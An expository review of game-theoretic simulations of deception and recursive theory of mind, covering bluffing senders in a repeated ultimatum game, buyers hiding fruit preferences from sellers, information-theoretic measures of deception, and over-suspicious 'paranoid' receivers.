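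The example in that paper involves a defender who is usually strong but occasionally weak, and an attacker who can't tell which. The defender always defends, even when weak, and the attacker attacks only if the defender retreats. These strategies form a Nash equilibrium, so neither player could do better by changing only its own strategy. The attacker may know that weak defenders bluff, but it still holds back because most defenders are strong. A weak defender can thus mislead an attacker that reasons equally deeply, just as poker players can bluff opponents who know about bluffing.

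The two-matrix game shows roughly how much difference depth makes. Renault (2018), in *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, analyses the same matrices with fully rational players who repeat the game indefinitely. If the informed player always picks the row that suits the true matrix, the other player learns which matrix it is and holds the informed player's payoff to 0. Ignoring the information does no better, because the other player can then choose the right-hand column, which pays 0 on average.

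The informed player's best strategy is to mislead some of the time. At the start, it picks the row that suits the true matrix with probability 3/4 and the misleading row with probability 1/4, then plays the chosen row for the rest of the game. A column player that sees the top row puts the probability of matrix 1 at 3/4. At that probability, the top row gives the informed player an average of 3, 1 or 1 points, depending on the column, so the informed player averages at least 1 point a round even if the column player knows the strategy.

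That puts the informed player 2 points ahead per round, compared with 7 in the simulation. The comparison is rough, because a 12-round game may let the informed player gain somewhat more than an endless one, but it suggests that most of the simulated deceiver's advantage came from facing an opponent that never suspected a bluff. The informed player can still cause a false belief in a quarter of games against Renault's rational column player, but that player's beliefs are correct on average and it allows for the risk.

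The depth condition and an intention condition both exclude the plain threshold sender, which leaves the receiver uncertain without meaning to, but the depth condition also excludes bluffs between agents of equal depth. Greater depth is therefore better left out of the definition of deception, though it does make deception more profitable.

### Which types are worth imitating

The deception works because the receiver considers a random sender possible and accepts low offers from one. Alon and colleagues argue that deception would occur even without a random type, as long as the victim treated some other type in a way that suited the deceiver better. This is true of the ultimatum game, but the deceiver would gain much less.

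Suppose the list contained only the two threshold senders. The sender with a threshold of 0.5 would not benefit from imitating the other, because the receiver would then demand more. The sender with a threshold of 0.1 could pretend that its threshold was 0.5. This would not help against a receiver with a threshold of 0, which accepts 0.5 anyway. But a receiver with a threshold of 0.35 would otherwise hold out for 0.8, leaving the sender with a total score of 0.4. The sender could raise its score to 2.4 by repeating its offer of 0.5 after a refusal. By comparison, imitating a random sender and offering 0.4 in every round would give it a score of 6.

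Random senders don't have to be common for the disguise to work when the temperature is low. Suppose only one sender in a thousand is random and the receiver knows this. At a temperature of 0.01, an opening offer of 0.2 leaves the receiver with odds of about 44,000 to 1 in favour of a random partner, because threshold senders almost never open that way. At a temperature of 0.1, threshold senders make unusual offers more often. Even an opening offer of 0.4 raises the odds of a random sender only about eightfold, so the receiver would put the probability at less than 1 per cent.

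## How buyers hide preferences and sellers discount what they see

A sender in the ultimatum game deceives by acting like a random sender. In 2023, Alon and colleagues studied a second game, in which no agent is random. A buyer hides its preferences by shopping as if it had different ones, and a seller who expects this gives the buyer's choice less weight. The two meet only once, for three stages, so the game isolates what a single choice can signal from what they might learn about each other over repeated rounds.

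### A purchase in three stages

The buyer enters a T-shaped maze with an apple at the end of one arm and an orange at the end of the other. It walks to one of the fruits and eats it, and its reward is the value it places on that fruit minus the distance it walked. The seller sees this choice and knows both distances, but doesn't know what the buyer likes. The seller then sets a price for each fruit. Finally, the buyer has to buy one of the two. It gains the value it places on that fruit minus the price, and the seller earns the price.

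The values of the two fruits add up to 10, and so do the distances and the prices. If the apple is worth 3 to the buyer, the orange is worth 7. Write *r* for the apple's value and *d* for its distance. In the first stage, the apple's advantage over the orange is

(*r* − *d*) − [(10 − *r*) − (10 − *d*)] = 2(*r* − *d*)

A buyer that considers only this stage therefore takes the apple when its value to the buyer exceeds its distance. By the same algebra, the buyer purchases the apple in the last stage when the apple's value exceeds its price.

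Buyers have odd depths of mentalising and sellers have even ones. All buyers want the same thing, as do all sellers, so agents in the same role differ only in how they model the other side. Buyers choose by the softmax rule at a temperature of 0.5, so a buyer that values the apple at 6 takes it 98 per cent of the time when both fruits are 5 steps away. (Alon and colleagues also call 0.5 an inverse temperature, which would make the figure 73 per cent, but they describe the probability as almost 1.) The worked examples below ignore the randomness in buyers' choices unless otherwise stated.

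### A naive buyer and a trusting seller

The depth −1 buyer treats its two choices as unrelated. It has no model of the seller, so it has no reason to conceal anything.

The depth-0 seller models this buyer. It starts with a flat prior over the apple's value, from 0 to 10, and updates it by Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. If the buyer walks 8 steps to the apple, the seller infers that the apple is worth at least 8 and prices it just below that, which makes a sale almost certain.

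A short walk is much less informative. If the apple is at distance 1 and the orange at distance 9, nine naive buyers in ten take the apple, and the seller learns only that the apple is worth more than 1 to the buyer. At a price *m* above 1, the buyer will buy the apple with probability (10 − *m*)/9, so the apple's expected revenue is *m*(10 − *m*)/9. This is highest at *m* = 5, and both fruits end up costing 5. Alon and colleagues' pricing formula counts revenue only from the fruit being priced. Including expected revenue from the orange raises the apple's price only slightly, to 5.25.

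If the buyer takes the orange instead, the seller concludes that the orange is worth at least 9 and charges about 9 for it.

### Taking the wrong fruit first

The depth-1 buyer simulates the seller's inference and pricing for each fruit it could take, then picks the one with the higher total over both stages. Here are the two options for a buyer that values the apple at 0.5 and the orange at 9.5, with the apple at distance 1:

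| | Orange first | Apple first |
|---|---|---|
| Value minus distance, first stage | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Later price of the orange | 9 | 5 |
| Value minus price when it buys the orange | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Buyer's total | 1 | 4 |
| Seller's revenue | 9 | 5 |

A naive buyer with these preferences takes the orange. The depth-1 buyer takes the apple, which it hardly likes, and gets the orange at a much lower price. The buyer gains 3 and the seller loses 4, so the bluff reduces their combined payoff by 1.

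A buyer that places no value on apples loses 2 by bluffing, the most any buyer can lose at this distance, but the bluff lowers the price of the orange by 4. Every depth-1 buyer therefore takes an apple this close, whatever its preferences.

A buyer gives up more reward by bluffing when the fruits are closer to equidistant, and buyers bluff more selectively. With the apple at distance 7, Alon and colleagues found that a depth-1 buyer was more likely to take the apple than the orange only if it valued the apple above about 7.5, whereas a naive buyer would switch at 7. A depth-1 buyer that values the apple at 7.2 tends to eat the nearby orange first, so that the seller will underestimate how much it likes apples. With both fruits at distance 5, a buyer that values the apple at 6 picks either fruit about equally often.

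### A seller that expects the bluff

The depth-2 seller uses the same Bayesian update as the depth-0 seller, but with the depth-1 buyer's policy as the likelihood. When the apple is at distance 1, the depth-1 buyer makes the same choice whatever its preference, so the seller learns nothing from the choice. The seller's posterior therefore equals its flat prior, and it charges the same price for both fruits.

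At this distance, the seller's suspicion makes its beliefs more accurate but doesn't raise its income. One in ten buyers who take the apple is bluffing, and the depth-2 seller, unlike the depth-0 seller, allows for this. But it can't tell which buyers are bluffing, so its best price is still about 5. Both sellers would earn 5 from the buyer in the table, but could have earned 9 if that buyer had chosen honestly.

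Suspicion is more useful when the buyer takes the farther fruit. A depth-1 buyer that walks 7 steps to an apple probably values it above 7.5, which justifies a higher price than the depth-0 seller would charge. For nearer apples, Alon and colleagues found that the depth-2 seller raised its price with distance, but less than proportionally, because some buyers might still be bluffing.

In a summary of an earlier version of the study, Alon and colleagues say that deeper agents dismiss others' actions as "cheap-talk", game theory's term for messages that don't directly affect the sender's payoff. The buyer's bluff does reduce the buyer's payoff, and the seller's willingness to believe the choice depends on the size of that loss. *Information-theoretic models of deception* (Kopp, Korb and Mills, 2018) simulated populations playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma and found that whether deceivers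 could persist was also highly sensitive to how much each deception reduced their payoff.

### Three measures of deception and belief

Alon and colleagues use three quantities from information theory to describe the game. None of them enters any agent's reward.

**How much the buyer reveals.** The mutual information between preference and action is

I(*r*; *a*) = H(*a*) − H(*a* | *r*)

where *a* is the first choice and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The formula compares how unpredictable the choice is to someone who doesn't know the buyer's preferences with how unpredictable it is to someone who does. Without noise, the second term is zero. A naive buyer reveals 1 bit when the fruits are equally far away and 0.47 bits when the apple is at distance 1, since the choice is then fairly predictable. The depth-1 buyer reveals nothing at distance 1.

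**How much the seller believes.** The Kullback–Leibler divergence of the seller's posterior from its prior is

D(*p*(*r* | *a*) ‖ *p*(*r*))

This is the average, under the posterior, of the logarithm of the posterior divided by the prior. It is zero if the seller's beliefs stay the same and grows the more they change. When a depth-0 seller sees a buyer take the apple at distance 1, it rules out a tenth of the possible values, an update of log₂(10/9), or 0.15 bits. Seeing the buyer take the orange would rule out nine tenths of them, an update of 3.3 bits.

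**How wrong the seller's model is.** The third measure is the divergence between the policy the buyer follows and the one the seller assumes:

D(*P*actual(*a* | *r*, *d*) ‖ *P*assumed(*a* | *r*, *d*))

With noise included, the depth-0 seller expects the buyer in the table to take the apple about 12 per cent of the time. The depth-1 buyer takes it almost every time, so the expected and actual policies diverge by about 3 bits. For a buyer that values both fruits at 5, the divergence is close to zero. Alon and colleagues interpret the divergence as a measure of both the seller's error and the buyer's success in deceiving it.

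The first measure cannot show whether a buyer is deceptive. If the fruits are equally far away, a buyer that always takes the one it likes less reveals a full bit to anyone who knows the trick, as much as an honest buyer would, but completely misleads a depth-0 seller. The third measure distinguishes these two buyers. Kopp and colleagues similarly distinguish hiding a message in noise from replacing it with a false one that looks real. A buyer's action can do either, depending on the seller. Taking the nearby apple gives a depth-0 seller a false belief but only leaves a depth-2 seller uninformed, so by the definition used here only the depth-0 seller is deceived.

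If the seller has the right model of the buyer, its average update equals the mutual information. For the naive buyer and the depth-0 seller at distance 1, the average is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.3, or about 0.47 bits, which is the amount the buyer reveals. With the depth-1 buyer, the seller still updates by 0.15 bits each time it sees the buyer take the apple, although the choice now contains no information. A gap between the average update and the mutual information is therefore a sign that the seller is too trusting or too suspicious.

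### When a small update counts as suspicion

Alon and colleagues treat a smaller belief update as a sign of a more sceptical seller, which is true only if the seller could have learned something from the buyer's choice. If the apple is right at the entrance, practically every naive buyer takes it, so a depth-0 seller learns nothing from the choice even though it trusts the buyer completely.

A better measure of suspicion is how far the seller's update differs from a trusting seller's in the same situation. The table makes this comparison in bits, using Alon and colleagues' switching point of 7.5 for an apple at distance 7 and, by symmetry, 2.5 for an apple at distance 3.

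| | Apple at 1 | Apple at 3 | Apple at 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revealed by the naive buyer | 0.47 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Revealed by the depth-1 buyer | 0 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Depth-0 seller's update after seeing the apple taken | 0.15 | 0.51 | 1.74 |
| Depth-2 seller's update after seeing the apple taken | 0 | 0.42 | 2.00 |

In the last column, the suspicious seller updates more than the trusting one. It expects buyers to take the near fruit as a bluff, so it infers that a buyer who takes the far one must like it a great deal. Suspicion can make some actions more convincing and others less convincing, and a measure that counts only small updates as suspicion would miss the first effect.

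When a buyer's choice confirms the seller's guess about the buyer's preferences, the seller keeps that guess but becomes more certain of it, so the divergence between its beliefs before and after the choice is above zero. The divergence is exactly zero only when the seller considers the choice uninformative and changes neither its guess nor its certainty.

The depth-2 seller's suspicion is well calibrated for the depth-1 buyer it expects, although Alon and colleagues call this seller "somewhat paranoid". At distance 1, that buyer's choice contains no information. The seller would be wrong to ignore the choice only if the buyer were naive.

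### Why further depth gains little

The depth-3 buyer knows that the seller expects a bluff, but it can do little about it. In the worked example, it could take the orange honestly, but the depth-2 seller would infer that only a buyer with a very strong preference for oranges would walk 9 steps for one, and would charge close to 9. The buyer therefore takes the apple and ends up with a total of 4, as the depth-1 buyer does. Moving to depth 1 raised the buyer's total from 1 to 4, and moving to depth 3 adds nothing more.

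Alon and colleagues found that the depth-3 buyer could deceive the seller only slightly, mainly when the fruits were about equally far away. At those distances, its choices tended to become less informative where the depth-1 buyer's became more informative, as happens when the apple's distance rises from 3 to 3.5. The depth-2 seller expects informative choices there and is readier to believe them, so the depth-3 buyer can mislead it a little. The depth-2 seller's model of the depth-3 buyer is also much more accurate than the depth-0 seller's model of the depth-1 buyer.

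Alon and colleagues suggest that the benefits of deeper reasoning level off in games like this one, and attribute this to the depth-2 seller's cautious pricing. Caution is especially effective here because the buyer has to buy one of the fruits. A seller that charges 5 for each fruit therefore earns 5 whatever the buyer prefers and however deeply the buyer reasons. The seller would lose this guarantee if the buyer could walk away.

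Other simulations find a similar pattern in some games but not others. *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?* (de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2013) compared agents in four competitive games. Agents with first- and second-order theory of mind clearly outperformed shallower opponents, while the third order added relatively little. In *Theory of Mind*, Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014) had agents with five depths of theory of mind play hundreds of rounds against each other. In a game that rewarded coordination, agents gained nothing from going beyond the paper's level 2. In hide and seek, a zero-sum game, the deeper agent always did better, although its advantage shrank as the gap in depth grew.

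Devaine and colleagues also simulated evolution, letting the types that scored better become more common. In hide and seek, the deepest type eventually replaced all the others. In the coordination game, the population settled into a mixture of levels 1 and 2. These studies number their levels differently from the buyer and seller study, so we can't directly compare the point at which greater depth stops helping. But the hide-and-seek result shows that competition doesn't by itself make greater depth useless. An agent can continue to benefit from greater depth if its opponent has no safe reply and keeps making choices the agent can predict.

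### What depth costs

Deeper reasoning also takes more computation, because the number of planning problems grows exponentially with depth. With ten possible models of the other agent, there are 10 problems at depth 1, 100 at depth 2 and 1,000 at depth 3. Each problem is a partially observable Markov decision process, which is hard to solve even on its own.

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi show that planning in an IPOMDP is PSPACE-hard when the interaction has a fixed length, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem solvable with memory that grows polynomially with the problem's size. No known method solves all such problems quickly. When the interaction has no end, the problem is undecidable, so no algorithm can solve every case. The buyer and seller game avoids these difficulties because it has only one strategic choice, between two fruits, so the buyer can search the whole tree of consequences.

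Recursion can take less computation. *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) describes a method for fully observable settings that takes on the order of *k* × *h* × |*S*|² computation, where *k* is the depth, *h* the number of steps ahead and |*S*| the number of states. Computation grows only linearly with depth because the method solves each level once and reuses the answer. The method doesn't help the seller here, because the seller can see every action but not the preferences behind it.

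In this game, each added level of depth multiplies the computation required but brings almost no further benefit after the first bluff and the seller's response to it. A buyer that had to pay for its own computation would have little reason to go beyond depth 1.

### Whether the deception was built in

Alon and colleagues present their result as support for the view, known as "reward is enough", that complex social behaviour can arise from maximising reward without any special incentive for it. They contrast their agents with those of Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, who put information directly into the training objective:

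J = expected reward + β × I(*A*; *G* | *S*)

The last term is the mutual information between the agent's action *A* and its goal *G*, given its position *S*. A positive β rewards the agent for making its goal obvious, and a negative β rewards it for hiding the goal.

Strouse and colleagues trained an agent called Alice, alone, on a 5 × 5 grid where the goal was either the top left or the top right corner. With a negative β, Alice learned to go straight up for as long as possible before turning. They then trained a second agent, Bob, who had to work out the goal by watching her. Bob took about 30 per cent longer to reach it when Alice hid her goal than when she shared it. Hiding the goal did not lengthen Alice's own path, because the route up the middle was just as short.

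In a second game, Alice could take a key that fitted only the correct door, or hide which door was correct by walking farther for a master key that fitted both. Without the hiding term, she always took the short route, and Bob, who started closer to the doors, tied or beat her nearly every time. With it, she learned to fetch the master key in about half of the training runs, and Bob then tied or beat her much less than half the time.

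Alice's objective rewards hiding at a fixed rate, even if nobody is watching. She has no model of Bob and never meets him during training. Strouse and colleagues intended this reward as a substitute for training against a real opponent, which may be expensive or dangerous. The depth-1 buyer gets no such reward, but it has an exact model of how the seller will interpret and price each choice, so it can hide its preferences selectively, when a lower price makes up for what it gives up by doing so.

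The buyer's bluff therefore requires a model of the seller as well as a reward to maximise, and the researchers supplied that model. The naive buyer also maximises reward, one stage at a time, but never deceives anyone. Alon and colleagues acknowledge a further condition, that the two agents' interests conflict.

*Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026) also uses no special incentive to deceive, but its agents learn their policies by training. The agents play games with hidden roles and estimate what each observer believes about their own role. An earlier method gave such agents a bonus for actions that made their true role look less likely. Sane and colleagues instead train a value function to predict the task reward from the observers' beliefs, then adjust the policy towards beliefs that lead to more reward. The agent can learn to hide its role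 from opponents and reveal it to allies without a bonus for either. This method outperformed the earlier one, most clearly in games that mixed cooperation with competition. Researchers must still specify how observers update their beliefs.

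## When suspicion is misplaced and what it costs

In the repeated ultimatum game, only the depth-2 receiver expects deception. It allows for a random sender and for two depth-1 senders, with thresholds of 0.1 and 0.5, that may imitate a random one. In their 2024 study, Alon and colleagues paired the depth-2 and depth-0 receivers with the same senders under the same settings. Suspicion earned the depth-2 receiver money with deceivers but cost it money with simpler senders.

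### How suspicion pays

A depth-1 sender that has pretended to be random takes a refused offer of 0.1 as a sign that the receiver's threshold is 0.35, and raises its offer to 0.4. The depth-2 receiver predicts this, so it refuses 0.1 even when its threshold is 0.

Suppose the sender opens with 0.4 and then drops to 0.1. Ignoring noise and discounting, a depth-0 receiver ends with 1.5 units and the sender with 10.5. A depth-2 receiver refuses 0.1 once, accepts 0.4 in the remaining ten rounds and ends with 4.4, leaving 6.6 for the sender. The 4.4 is more than the 3.5 a depth-0 receiver gets from an undisguised threshold sender, because the depth-2 receiver needs only one refusal instead of five.

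The sender still gets the larger share. It doesn't believe that any receiver has a threshold above 0.35, so it would dismiss a refusal of a 0.4 offer as a mistake, and the receiver cannot push the offer any higher. Alon and colleagues found that the pretence mainly improved the offers of senders with a threshold of 0.5. Senders with a threshold of 0.1 were already more generous.

The receiver's refusal is deception in the full sense because it gives a depth-1 sender false beliefs about the receiver's threshold. A plain threshold sender has no such beliefs.

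In the trust game, an investor decides how much money to hand to a trustee, the money grows, and the trustee chooses how much to return. A suspicious investor can only respond by investing less. *A Model of Risk and Mental State Shifts during Social Interaction* (2017) describes simulations, averaged over 200 games, in which the trustee is inclined to exploit the investor. Investors who reasoned one level deeper than the trustee saw through the deception and invested less. Trustees who reasoned one level deeper than the investor exploited the investor successfully. Even when suspicion is justified, investing less keeps the money safe but gives up its growth.

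### A slow start with random senders

A deceiver's first offers also look random, so a depth-2 receiver that sees random-looking offers allows for the possibility of deception. It took about five rounds on average to recognise a truly random sender, compared with two for the depth-0 receiver. In the 2023 pilot, which had ten rounds and a temperature of 0.05, Alon and colleagues counted the rounds until the receiver assigned a 99 per cent probability to its partner being random. The depth-2 receiver again took much longer.

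Five rounds is longer than a receiver should need, given how the deceivers actually behave. Depth-1 senders open with offers between 0.1 and 0.4, and a random sender's first offer falls outside that range seven times in eleven. A receiver that expected deceivers to stay within the range could therefore often rule out a deceiver after one round. The depth-2 receiver probably expects a wider variety of offers, because it predicts a deceiver's behaviour by sampling possible futures, which gives imprecise estimates.

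The receiver loses little from the delay itself. Suppose it refuses every offer of 0.3 or less for five rounds, in case the sender is a deceiver that it can push into offering 0.4. If the sender is actually random, the receiver gives up an average of (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3) ÷ 11, or about 0.055, per round. Over five rounds it loses about 0.27, out of the 6 units that a receiver with a threshold of 0 can expect from a random sender over the whole game.

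It is also unclear whether the receiver is too suspicious. Its prior gives each of the three types the same probability, so it starts with a two-thirds probability that the sender is a potential deceiver. If two-thirds of the senders it met were potential deceivers, five rounds of caution might be about right. A depth-0 receiver that reached a conclusion after two rounds would then be too trusting in general, although right about this sender. Runs with a single kind of sender can measure how much caution lowers the receiver's payoff, but they can't show that the caution is excessive.

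### Mistaking a threshold sender for a random one

The depth-2 receiver loses much more with plain threshold senders. These open with 0, but the receiver considers only two kinds of sender: a random one, which opens with 0 one time in eleven, and a depth-1 one, which almost never does because the offer would identify it. The receiver therefore concludes that the sender is random.

A receiver that believes this has no reason to refuse anything above its threshold. If its threshold is 0, it is indifferent to the opening offer of 0. If it accepts, the sender offers 0 for the rest of the game. If it refuses, the sender offers 0.1, the receiver accepts, and the offers stay at 0.1. Here are the approximate totals over 12 rounds for a receiver with a threshold of 0, without noise or discounting:

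| Receiver | Sender | Receiver's money | Sender's money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth 0 | Depth 1, disguised as random | 1.5 | 10.5 |
| Depth 2 | Depth 1, disguised as random | 4.4 | 6.6 |
| Depth 0 | Plain threshold sender | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Depth 2 | Plain threshold sender | 0 or 1.1 | 12 or 9.9 |

A receiver with a threshold of 0.35 loses less. It refuses offers of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 because they are below its threshold, and these refusals happen to push the sender up to 0.4. It then accepts 0.4 in each of the last eight rounds, scoring 0.05 each time, or 0.4 in total. A depth-0 receiver with the same threshold also refuses 0.4, and then refuses 0.5 once to see whether the sender will go higher. It scores 1.8 if the sender does and 0.9 if it doesn't.

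Alon and colleagues attribute the loss to the receiver accepting offers when refusing a few would reveal that the sender responds to pressure. The mistake soon becomes permanent, because accepting 0.1 caps all later offers at 0.1. The receiver is at first wrong to believe that it cannot push the sender any higher, but this becomes true the first time it accepts.

The receiver does encounter some evidence against its belief, although Alon and colleagues say it never does. A random sender that had just offered 0.1 would repeat it ten times in a row in about 4 games out of 100 billion. A deceiver would be much more likely to repeat the offer, but the receiver ruled out a deceiver after the opening offer, and at this temperature 11 more offers can't reverse that. Alon and colleagues later gave agents a detector for behaviour that fits none of the types the agents know, but it can also raise false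 alarms.

### Whether this is paranoia

Alon and colleagues present the depth-2 receiver as a model of paranoia, and in 2026 Alon still called its behaviour "paranoid-like". According to the 2024 paper, people with high paranoia tend to blame bad events on others' malicious intentions. A receiver that mistakes a threshold sender for a random one does the opposite, because it believes its partner has no intentions towards it.

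The paper's discussion nevertheless describes deep agents as trapped in the belief that a sophisticated partner will try to deceive them. This fits the first few rounds with a random sender, but not the games in which the receiver loses the most. On a web page about the pilot, Alon and colleagues similarly write that deep agents classify random partners as sophisticated deceivers. But the pilot measured how long receivers took to become 99 per cent sure that a random partner was random, so they did eventually classify it correctly.

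The depth-2 receiver would have earned more from the threshold sender if it had been more paranoid and taken the sender for a deceiver. It would then have pretended to have a threshold of 0.35 and refused everything below 0.4. The sender would have reached 0.4 in the fifth round, and the receiver would have collected 3.2 units, almost as much as the 3.5 that a depth-0 receiver gets. Instead, it gets 1.1 at most. With a random sender, the suspicion that resembles paranoia reduces the receiver's earnings by about 0.27. The loss with a threshold sender is much larger, and it happens because the receiver gives up on influencing the sender.

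The paper also uses the word "helplessness", which fits this loss better. "Over-mentalising" accurately describes its cause, because the receiver wrongly assumes that any sender with a goal must be reasoning about the receiver. The comparison with paranoia is more convincing as an account of how the false belief persists. Alon and colleagues point out that people with persecutory delusions are biased against evidence that contradicts their beliefs. The receiver likewise settles on a belief quickly and then acts in a way that keeps it from being corrected.

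### Noise that looks intended

At a temperature of 0.01, a depth-1 sender hardly ever makes a mistake, so any random-looking offers it makes must be deliberate. At a temperature of 1.0, it might make the same offers by accident. Alon and colleagues tested whether this difference affects the depth-2 receiver.

In the noisy runs, the receiver mistook a random sender for a depth-1 sender with a threshold of 0.1 that was choosing carelessly. It favored a threshold of 0.1 over 0.5 because the offers were too high for a sender that wants to keep half the money. Alon and colleagues call this imagined sender "benign". They conclude that the receiver develops a false belief in malice only when there is noise and the receiver takes that noise to be intended.

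In this claim, "noise" means both the scatter in a random sender's offers and the temperature, which governs how often agents make mistakes. A threshold sender at a temperature of 0.01 has almost none of either, but the receiver makes its most damaging error with this sender. Noise may be necessary for the receiver to suspect a deceiver where there is none, but over-mentalising can harm the receiver without it.

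The word "benign" is also an interpretation. The receiver has beliefs about its partner's threshold, depth and beliefs, but nothing in the model represents goodwill or malice. The supposedly benign sender has the same threshold and depth as one that would deceive the receiver at lower noise. By this measure, the receiver over-mentalises more in the noisy runs, because it ends up attributing depth to a random sender, which has none. At low noise, it eventually recognises that this sender is random.

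Bayes' rule also doesn't obviously explain this belief. If a Bayesian agent's list of possible types includes the true one, the probability it gives that type, averaged over many games, will be at least as high as at the start. The random sender is on the receiver's list and starts at one third, so its average probability shouldn't fall below that. If the receiver strongly favoured the careless depth-1 sender, the cause would have to be chance over 20 runs or errors in the sampling method that estimates a depth-1 sender's behaviour. Alon and colleagues describe the receivers' beliefs in these runs but not their earnings, so the effect of high noise on the cost of over-mentalising is unknown.

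### Depth, base rates and tests

When a depth-2 receiver faces a threshold sender, it starts with a wrong assumption about depth. The sender's true type is therefore not among the types the receiver considers, so no number of offers can correct the mistake.

Wrong base rates are a milder problem, because the true type is on the list and evidence can correct its prior probability. Suppose one sender in ten is a deceiver and the rest are random, but a receiver's prior puts the share of deceivers at two in three. The receiver will be far too suspicious after an opening offer of 0.3. But if the next offer is 0.8, which a deceiver would hardly ever make, the receiver will drop its suspicion at once.

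Even a receiver with the right list of sender types and the right base rates will misjudge some senders if it doesn't test its beliefs. Not testing may be sensible, since refusing an offer to test a sender costs money. It is a mistake only if the receiver overlooks what it could gain from the test. The depth-2 receiver plans ahead and considers how each sender type it thinks possible would respond to a refusal. It doesn't test for a plain threshold sender because it gives that type zero probability, so the lack of tests follows from its wrong assumption about depth.

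### When a refusal is worth its cost

An illustrative example shows how little doubt is needed to justify a test. A receiver is considering an offer of 0.1, and there are ten rounds still to come. Refusing costs 0.1. If the sender responds to pressure, a refusal will lead it to pay 0.3 instead of 0.1 in each of the ten rounds, for a gain of 2. If *p* is the probability that the sender is responsive, refusing pays when

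2*p* > 0.1, or *p* > 0.05

The receiver therefore does better on average by refusing if it thinks there is more than a 5 per cent chance that the sender is responsive, so it should refuse even when it is 90 per cent sure that the sender is random.

The required probability rises as the game goes on, because fewer rounds remain in which to collect the higher offers. It is 10 per cent with five rounds left and 50 per cent with one. Tests are therefore worth the most at the start, when the receiver knows the least.

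The threshold senders in the simulations concede slightly more slowly than the sender in this example, raising their offers by only 0.1 after each refusal. A receiver that refuses 0.1 and then 0.2 gets 0.3 in each of the remaining nine rounds, for a total of 2.7. Accepting 0.1 throughout would yield 1.1, so refusing gains 1.6. If the sender offers 0.1 whatever happens, the receiver can stop refusing after one round and lose only 0.1. Refusing therefore breaks even when the probability of facing a threshold sender is 0.1 ÷ 1.7, or about 6 per cent.

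This calculation applies only if the receiver hasn't yet accepted 0.1. If it accepts a few low offers before testing the sender, the test no longer gains it anything.

### Spreading belief over several depths

The main objection to the 2024 result is that it depends on the rule that every partner with a goal is exactly one level below the receiver. Alon and colleagues point to an alternative in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* (Camerer, Ho and Chong, 2004), where players believe that others are spread over all the levels below their own.

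In that model, players at step 0 choose at random, and players at step *k* respond as well as they can to a mixture of steps 0 to *k* − 1. The share of the population at each step follows a Poisson distribution:

f(*k*) = e^(−τ) τ^*k* ÷ *k*!

where τ is the average number of steps. Each player knows the relative sizes of the groups below but ignores the possibility that others think as deeply or more deeply. Camerer and colleagues estimated τ from experiments such as the beauty contest game, where people pick a number from 0 to 100 and the one closest to two thirds of the average wins. The median estimate over 24 sets of data from this game was 1.61, and values between 1 and 2 could explain the results of nearly 100 games.

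Camerer and colleagues also considered a rule under which each player believes everyone else is exactly one step below. They report that it fits the data about as well but leads to "increasingly irrational expectations". If τ is 1.5, the players below step 3 are about 28 per cent at step 0, 41 per cent at step 1 and 31 per cent at step 2. Under this rule, a player at step 3 believes they are all at step 2, and players at higher steps are even further from the truth. The rule can also lead to odd behaviour in a game where firms decide whether to enter a market, with players at odd steps entering when demand is high and those at even steps entering when it is low.

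If the depth-2 receiver used a mixture, senders could only be at steps 0 and 2, counting depth −1 as step 0. With τ at 1.5, the receiver would give a probability of 47 per cent to depth −1 and 53 per cent to depth 1. Suppose it splits the 47 per cent equally between the random sender and the two plain threshold senders. Like the depth-0 receiver, it would then be about 96 per cent sure that it faces a threshold sender after an opening offer of 0 at low noise.

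The weights don't need to be accurate. If the receiver gives plain threshold senders a weight of only 1 per cent and random senders 33 per cent, an opening offer of 0 still raises the probability of a threshold sender to about 25 per cent, well above the level at which refusing becomes worthwhile. The receiver loses nothing by refusing an offer of 0 anyway, and if the next offer is 0.1, the probability rises to nearly 80 per cent.

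A mixture can still have the wrong base rates. *The Architecture of Illusion* (2026) analyses players who overestimate how sophisticated others are. For a player at step *k*, it multiplies the share at each lower step *h* by *p*^(*k* − *h*), where *p* is at most 1, which is equivalent to replacing τ with τ ÷ *p*. When *p* is 1, this is the model of Camerer and colleagues. If *p* is 0.5 and τ is 1.5, a player at step 3 believes that 12 per cent of the players below are at step 0, instead of 28 per cent, and that 53 per cent are at step 2. As *p* approaches 0, all the weight moves to the step just below the player's own. The depth-2 receiver's strict rule is therefore the limiting case of this bias, and the only case that evidence cannot correct.

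A mixture would not help the depth-2 receiver recognise random senders faster, because it already considers them possible. In the example above, a mixture would probably slow recognition, because it lowers the random sender's prior from 33 to 16 per cent. The receiver would also still be unable to recognise a depth-3 sender.

The extra computation depends on how the agent plans. *A Computable Game-Theoretic Framework for Multi-Agent Theory of Mind* (Zhu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compares the two rules. An agent that places everyone one level below itself has to solve one planning problem for each level, and can reuse the solutions for the rest of the game. An agent that assumes a mixture of levels has to solve them again whenever its beliefs change, because its best response changes too. An exact solution would also have to account for the agent's uncertainty, which can make the problem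 undecidable. Zhu and colleagues avoid this by calculating the value of each action against each level separately and averaging the results. This shortcut assumes the agent's uncertainty will vanish after the next move, so it ignores the value of any information an action might reveal, though it would still count the higher offers that a refusal wins from a threshold sender.

Zhu and colleagues also let the agent learn the average depth. It starts with an estimate of *a* ÷ *b*, and after *m* rounds in which the partner plays at levels *k*₁ to *k*ₘ, the estimate becomes

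(*a* + *k*₁ + … + *k*ₘ) ÷ (*b* + *m*)

If *a* is 4 and *b* is 2, the agent expects an average level of 2, but after five rounds at level 0 it expects 0.57. Updating is harder in bargaining because the receiver doesn't observe these levels. It has to infer whether a low offer came from a random sender, a threshold sender or a deceiver. Zhu and colleagues left experiments to later work.

### Adjusting the depth

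Alon and colleagues also suggest letting the receiver change its depth of reasoning during the game, for example by reasoning less deeply once it has learned that its partner isn't trying to deceive it. This would make choosing the depth part of the agent's task, as Wagner and colleagues recommend. *The Theory of Mind Utility* (2026) offers a formal rule for stopping. The agent adds levels of reasoning until the benefit of another level falls below a fixed cost, and never goes beyond its own capacity or the sophistication it attributes to its partner. This rule would prevent over-mentalising only if the agent's estimate of its partner's sophistication was accurate.

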